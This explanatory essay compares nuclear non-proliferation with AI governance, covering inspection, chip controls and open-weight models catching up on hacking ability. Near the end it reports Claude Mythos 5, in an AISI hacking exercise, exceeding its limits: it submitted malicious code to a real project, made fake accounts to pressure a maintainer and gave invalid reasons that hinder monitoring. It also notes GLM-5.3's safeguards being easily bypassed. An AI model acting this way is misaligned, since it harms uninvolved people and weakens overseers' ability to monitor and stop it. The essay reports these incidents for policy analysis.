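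The abrupt rise in hacking ability between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview supports the sponsors' main argument. If a developer can't predict what its next model will be able to do, a law that applies only once superintelligence appears may come too late, so it is sensible to watch for earlier signs. Governments similarly restricted exports of enrichment and reprocessing plants before a buyer had made a bomb with them.

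But a trait can justify closer inspection without justifying a ban on every system that has it. Hacking ability also helps Firefox's developers fix their browser, and a model that speeds up AI research may speed up safety research too. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI, and he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". As worded, though, the precursor ban could stop some of the models most likely to produce them. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the AI safety campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

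According to Casar, some people, including some in the tech industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department towards such an agreement. The week the bill was introduced, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

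### A narrower bill

Congress has not passed the bill (S. 5493 in the Senate). It faced what Cappelletti called "long odds" from the start in a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

Casar has since suggested starting with a smaller bill. In an interview released on 11 November, he said "a really important priority" for the new Congress was a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought it might win some Republican votes.

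Asked how such a ban would work, Casar referred to the existing bill. But according to Reason, that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. The skinny bill would therefore need new wording, and its effect would depend on whether it banned an ability or an activity. A ban on models that can speed up AI research would cover much the same systems as the present bill. A ban on letting AI design and train its successors without human direction would not cover the small chatbot or the protein model, and Anthropic could keep selling Fable 5.2. To enforce this second ban, officials would have to inspect how companies do their research and decide how much human direction is enough.

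## Where the nuclear and AI cases match and where they differ

Inspection works better for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) studied 24 technologies that governments have used to arm themselves, from torpedoes to nuclear plants, to see why treaties limited some and not others. Nearly all were dual-use to some degree, so dual use alone could not explain the difference. They traced much of it to distinguishability, which is how easily military uses can be told apart from civilian ones, and integration, which is how widely a technology is used within the military and the civilian economy.

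Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It is low when the two look alike, come from the same development work or are found in similar places, or when an owner can switch quickly between them. Inspectors then have to look more closely. Warships had large guns and heavy armour that merchant ships lacked, so in 1922 the great naval powers could limit their battleships and use their own intelligence services to check compliance, without inspections.

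Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology, and it determines how much an inspection reveals. If a country uses the same equipment for many purposes, a foreign inspector checking one of them will also learn about the others. An inspector at a civilian drone factory, for instance, could find out how many military drones the country might build in a war.

Arms control agreements are hardest to reach when military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is widespread, because governments then need intrusive inspections but can't accept what the inspections would reveal. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone". Space technology entered the dead zone in the 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators often asked to put the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite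 weapons. In 1984 the US government told Congress that it could not verify a complete ban, and that inspections might disclose too much about its other work in space. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

### Where nuclear technology and AI fall

Vaynman and Volpe rate nuclear technology low both on how easily its military and civilian uses can be told apart and on how closely it is integrated with other activities. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can look exactly like one that enriches it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. But nuclear technology has few uses, and governments keep it apart from their other activities, so the inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal nuclear industrial secrets. They mentioned no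 wider military risk, and they saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they were not building a bomb. Vaynman and Volpe call the resulting problem severe but surmountable.

They expect AI to fall in the dead zone because a military AI system may differ from a civilian one only in its software, and because AI is spreading into so many weapons and products that governments will probably refuse to let rivals examine it.

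This forecast goes beyond their evidence. They excluded technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity, and AI mostly belongs in that group. They also studied agreements between governments that feared each other. A government that inspects companies on its own territory doesn't reveal secrets to an enemy. Britain's AISI already tests American companies' models. So the dead zone is a much stronger argument against relying on a treaty between the United States and China than against national rules.

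In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) see "hard lines between peaceful and military use" in nuclear technology, because a power station needs neither bomb-grade uranium nor reprocessing. They find no such line in AI, where a system that helps chemists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

The disagreement comes mostly from considering different facilities. Vaynman and Volpe rated the capacity to make fissile material, while Klyman and Piliero had in mind light-water reactors that run on supplied fuel. For a country with only such reactors, the line between civilian and military use is nearly as clear as Klyman and Piliero suggest. They go too far in saying that reprocessing and bomb-grade enrichment have no peaceful purpose, since some countries recycle plutonium as fuel and many research reactors have run on highly enriched uranium. Vaynman and Volpe's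 rating fits better for a country that owns an enrichment plant, as Iran did.

How easily an inspector can tell civilian from military AI also depends on when the inspector looks. In *The GPT Dilemma*, written at OpenAI, Hickey (2024) follows a general-purpose model from its ingredients (data, training methods and computing power) to its use. Hickey thinks computing power offers the best chance of telling civilian from military work, even though the same computers could simulate the climate or a war. Once the model exists, the more general it is, the harder it is to tell its uses apart. For example, a model trained to help doctors with diagnosis could also help sort the wounded on a battlefield. When the developer deploys the model, its choice of customers and its rules for them again give outsiders some evidence of how the model is used.

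### The cases side by side

Vaynman and Volpe's two properties concern what inspectors can see and the drawbacks of inspection. How much suspicion is reasonable also depends on whether anyone can withhold the dangerous step, and on what people would lose if a government restricted the whole activity.

| Case | What peaceful and harmful uses share | Dangerous step | Can outsiders see it? | Can anyone withhold it? | Cost of restricting the whole activity |
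|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power stations on imported fuel | Reactor, staff, plutonium in used fuel | Reprocessing | Usually, though a small, quickly built plant might escape notice | Yes; the supplier can take the used fuel back | Electricity with little air pollution |
| India's CIRUS research reactor | Reactor, staff, plutonium | Removing fuel early and reprocessing it | Yes; foreign officials noticed years ahead | Canada could have demanded inspection before start-up | Research, training and medical isotopes |
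| Iran's enrichment | Centrifuges | Enriching beyond reactor fuel | Only while inspectors have access | Only before the country has mastered centrifuges | Fuel for most of the world's reactors, if every country had to stop |
| Hacking by AI | Understanding of code | Writing an exploit | By the developer, on its own computers | Yes, until a similar open-weight model appears | Help with programming and with repairing flaws |
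| Code-breaking by AI | Advanced mathematics | Turning a weakness into a usable attack | Hardly; it looks like ordinary research | Companies can keep findings secret, but the ability remains | Mathematical research and early warning of weak encryption |
| Biology in AI | Facts about organisms and scientific reasoning | Helping someone make a dangerous organism | Partly, from users' requests and laboratory purchases | The facts, in small models; nobody knows about the reasoning | Drug design and medical research |

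The closest matches are between particular parts of each technology. Enrichment resembles hacking, because the same centrifuges make reactor fuel and bomb material, and the same understanding of code can be used to fix software or attack it. In both cases the owner's choices matter more than the equipment. Specialised biology is more like a power station that runs on imported fuel, because a supplier may be able to withhold the dangerous part and provide the rest.

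In the nuclear cases, the restrictions that reduce the danger are mostly different from those that sacrifice the benefits. A country can give up enrichment and reprocessing without losing any electricity, as long as someone sells it fuel. With hacking and code-breaking, a restriction tight enough to remove the danger would also remove much of the benefit. Broad restrictions on AI therefore sacrifice more benefits than broad restrictions on nuclear power, but targeted restrictions on AI also leave more of the danger in place.

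### The case against the comparison

Leaders of AI companies have often cited the IAEA as a model. Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have called for an international agency on the scale of the IAEA, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has pointed to it as a guide. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that such proposals rest on a bad analogy, for three reasons.

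The article first compares how useful the two technologies are. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and its most important political application is a weapon. AI has uses in nearly every industry, most of them unrelated to weapons. A model might make it easier for a country to build a weapon of mass destruction, but so would more physics doctorates, and governments don't regulate doctorates as they do weapons.

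The point about usefulness is a good argument against broad restrictions. The comparison with doctorates is weaker, because a doctorate takes years and trains one person, whereas a model can help millions of people at once, including someone with no training who wants a working exploit overnight. The article also appeared in June 2025, ten months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, when it was easier to call such dangers hypothetical.

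The article claims that AI has no ingredient as easy to control as fissile material. It describes the system built around the IAEA as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get without them. Bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, but people can copy a trained model or a training method without limit.

This is the most important of the three differences, though the article makes nuclear technology sound easier to control than it was. Natural uranium is fairly common, so suppliers could restrict only the means of enriching it, and much of that was knowledge, which A. Q. Khan stole and sold. Even with his drawings, Iran needed well over a decade to get as far as the plant at Natanz, whereas someone who downloads an AI model can start using it the same day.

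The article argues that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and that even an old, crude one changes how other countries treat its owner. AI's value increases gradually, so there is no single threshold that a treaty could stop countries from crossing.

A state either has a finished bomb or does not, but its ability to build one also grows by degrees, as Iran's did with each increase in its enrichment level. Safeguards exist largely to monitor that ability. AI does not always improve smoothly, as the sudden jump in exploit-building with Mythos Preview showed. For a criminal who could not write an exploit before, such a jump is close to gaining a weapon.

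AI Frontiers argues instead for using institutions that already set standards for particular fields, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that where governments can't verify limits on a technology, they could agree to limit behaviour instead. Klyman and Piliero give an example from 2015, when Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged not to steal intellectual property by hacking, although neither country gave up the ability to do so.

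Rules about behaviour sacrifice few benefits because they leave the useful technology alone. But Vaynman and Volpe concede that under such rules governments can respond only after the damage is done, and India's promise to use the CIRUS reactor peacefully clearly failed in this way. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also rests on a promise about behaviour, but it added inspectors who could check nuclear material before anyone made a bomb.

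### Chips as a point of control

Supporters of the comparison reply that AI does have a physical ingredient. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that advanced AI chips now have the kind of strategic importance that uranium had in the nuclear era. To keep these chips from terrorist groups and small hostile states, they want governments to monitor shipments, keep inventories and build location reporting into the chips. They also want companies to guard their trained models against theft.

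The supply of chips is concentrated enough to make this plausible. AI Frontiers itself acknowledges that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Nvidia, an American company, dominates the design of these chips. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

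Large data centres are also hard to hide. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that thousands of connected chips need a great deal of power and cooling. Outsiders can therefore detect a big training run before the model is finished. In this respect, the largest AI projects are easier to detect than secret centrifuge plants.

Smuggling is the most familiar of several weaknesses in chip controls. AI Frontiers cites reports that smugglers have taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China despite American export controls. It also predicts that the chip industry's present concentration will be temporary, because the controls give Chinese companies a reason to develop substitutes.

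Developers also keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing. Suppose that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After two years, developers could match a model that had taken 8 × 10²⁵ operations with about 9 × 10²⁴, which is below the 10²⁵ threshold in European law. Officials would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover models of the same ability, and each reduction would extend the rules to more small developers. Bomb-makers can also find ways to use less uranium, but there is a physical minimum, and nobody knows of a comparable limit for AI.

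A more basic problem is that AI models don't depend on chips in the way bombs depend on fissile material. Every bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, so a government that controls the material limits the number of bombs. Training a model takes a huge number of chips, but anyone with a copy can then run it on far fewer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card match the best models within a year. Controlling chips can slow the creation of new models, but it does little about models already released.

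The same machines do both permitted and forbidden work. Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. An inspector checking a declaration might ask how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what they are training. The answers could reveal which sites do military work, where the country is short of computing power, and how a leading company runs its most valuable process. Each government would hold back information for fear of this. The other side would then doubt the incomplete answers and ask for still more access.

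Nuclear negotiators met the same difficulty. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each inspection was also a chance to spy. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests. Daley concludes that even with better instruments, governments still have to decide how much doubt to accept.

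He would try to design monitoring that reveals only whether a country has complied, and that lets the inspected country check what the monitors have collected. He says it is still conjecture whether this can work against a determined state, but he defends watching large training runs as a useful warning for the near future. The evidence on chips supports this modest aim better than it supports treating chips like uranium.

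Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence as well as inspection to restrain the largest powers. They expect rivals to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that aims at dominance, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. The bombing of Iran's nuclear plants is a discouraging precedent, because inspectors afterwards no longer knew where the enriched uranium was. A trained model would be much easier to move.

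### How long withholding works

A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can withhold the model's dangerous abilities only until someone releases an open-weight model that has them too. Researchers estimate how long this takes by finding when a closed model first performed as well as the best open-weight model.

Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind this estimate. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Among closed models, GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, GPT-5.5 reached 162 and Mythos Preview 165 in April, and the best had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores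 come from only a few tests.

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap in general ability seems to be smaller. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about three months behind.

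| Source | Date of estimate | Ability | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

The hacking estimates do not show that the delay grew between July and October, because AISI compared release dates while Barry counted back from the day of the estimate. Barry's method adds the time since the open-weight model came out. In Raschka's figures, for example, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its parameters on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later. All these figures start from a closed model's release, but companies may have had the ability privately for some time before that.

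Restricting access to an AI model can give defenders a head start. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and those defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to the company's report *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). About five months after Mythos Preview was announced, GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on.

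Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in making open-weight models look reckless, but other evidence supports its claim about the model's ability. In a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users had received the updates. It did this for six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each.

By November 2026, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about the same hacking ability as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had limited to vetted organisations in June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, although neither finished the hardest one.

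Withholding technology has delayed its spread far longer for enrichment than for AI, where the delay is a matter of months. Most countries still have no enrichment plant eight decades after the first ones were built, and even countries that obtained stolen designs needed years of engineering. Developers also can't recall an openly released model from everyone who has copied it, whereas a country that buys reactor fuel can send it back after use.

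The value of a few months depends on what people can do with them. A well-staffed software project can repair hundreds of flaws in that time, as Mozilla did. Neglected software may get no repairs at all, and defences against a new disease take much longer to prepare than a software update. AISI warns that its estimates apply only to hacking, so the delay may be different in biology. There, though, the developer of an open-weight model can at least filter the training data before release.

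Preventing open release would also have drawbacks. AISI notes that people can run open-weight models privately without sending data to the developer, adapt them to particular jobs and use them for safety research that requires access to the parameters. The models are also cheap to run. One long attempt on AISI's simulated company network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, a predecessor of GLM-5.3. The low price and privacy that help criminals also help legitimate users, such as a hospital that must keep its records on site.

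### When the model does the harm

The comparison so far has covered only danger that comes from people, such as a government that wants a bomb or a criminal who wants an exploit. An AI model that works on its own can also do harm that nobody requested. The link between reactors and bombs involves no similar risk, because plutonium does not leave a power station unless someone takes it.

During a hacking exercise that AISI ran in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people who had no part in the exercise. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says this caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts actions outside the intended limits in 9 of 43 attempts. The model had internet access and ran without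 the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models.

The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people were part of a simulation. This would be a partial excuse if the model had really believed it, but *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in re-creations of the exercise it frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar but less marked results.

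The nearest nuclear equivalent is an accident such as Chernobyl, which nobody intended either. One difference is that an AI model, unlike a failing reactor, can invent a false identity to get past a person in its way. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that when a model gives invalid reasons for its actions, people monitoring it will find it harder to recognise what has gone wrong.

Checking the customer is a form of targeted suspicion that works fairly well for nuclear technology, but it is less effective against harm of this kind. Vetting users and blocking dangerous requests would not have helped, because AISI was as trustworthy a user as Anthropic could have found and had asked for something legitimate. The useful precautions limit the model's own freedom to act, such as by restricting what it can connect to, monitoring it and making sure someone can stop it quickly. AISI no longer leaves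 internet access on by default in its hacking tests.

These precautions have to cover every capable model that works unsupervised, whoever is using it and however harmless the task, but they need not cover AI as a whole. A protein language model only makes predictions about proteins, and a small chatbot can't directly affect the outside world unless someone connects it to other programs.
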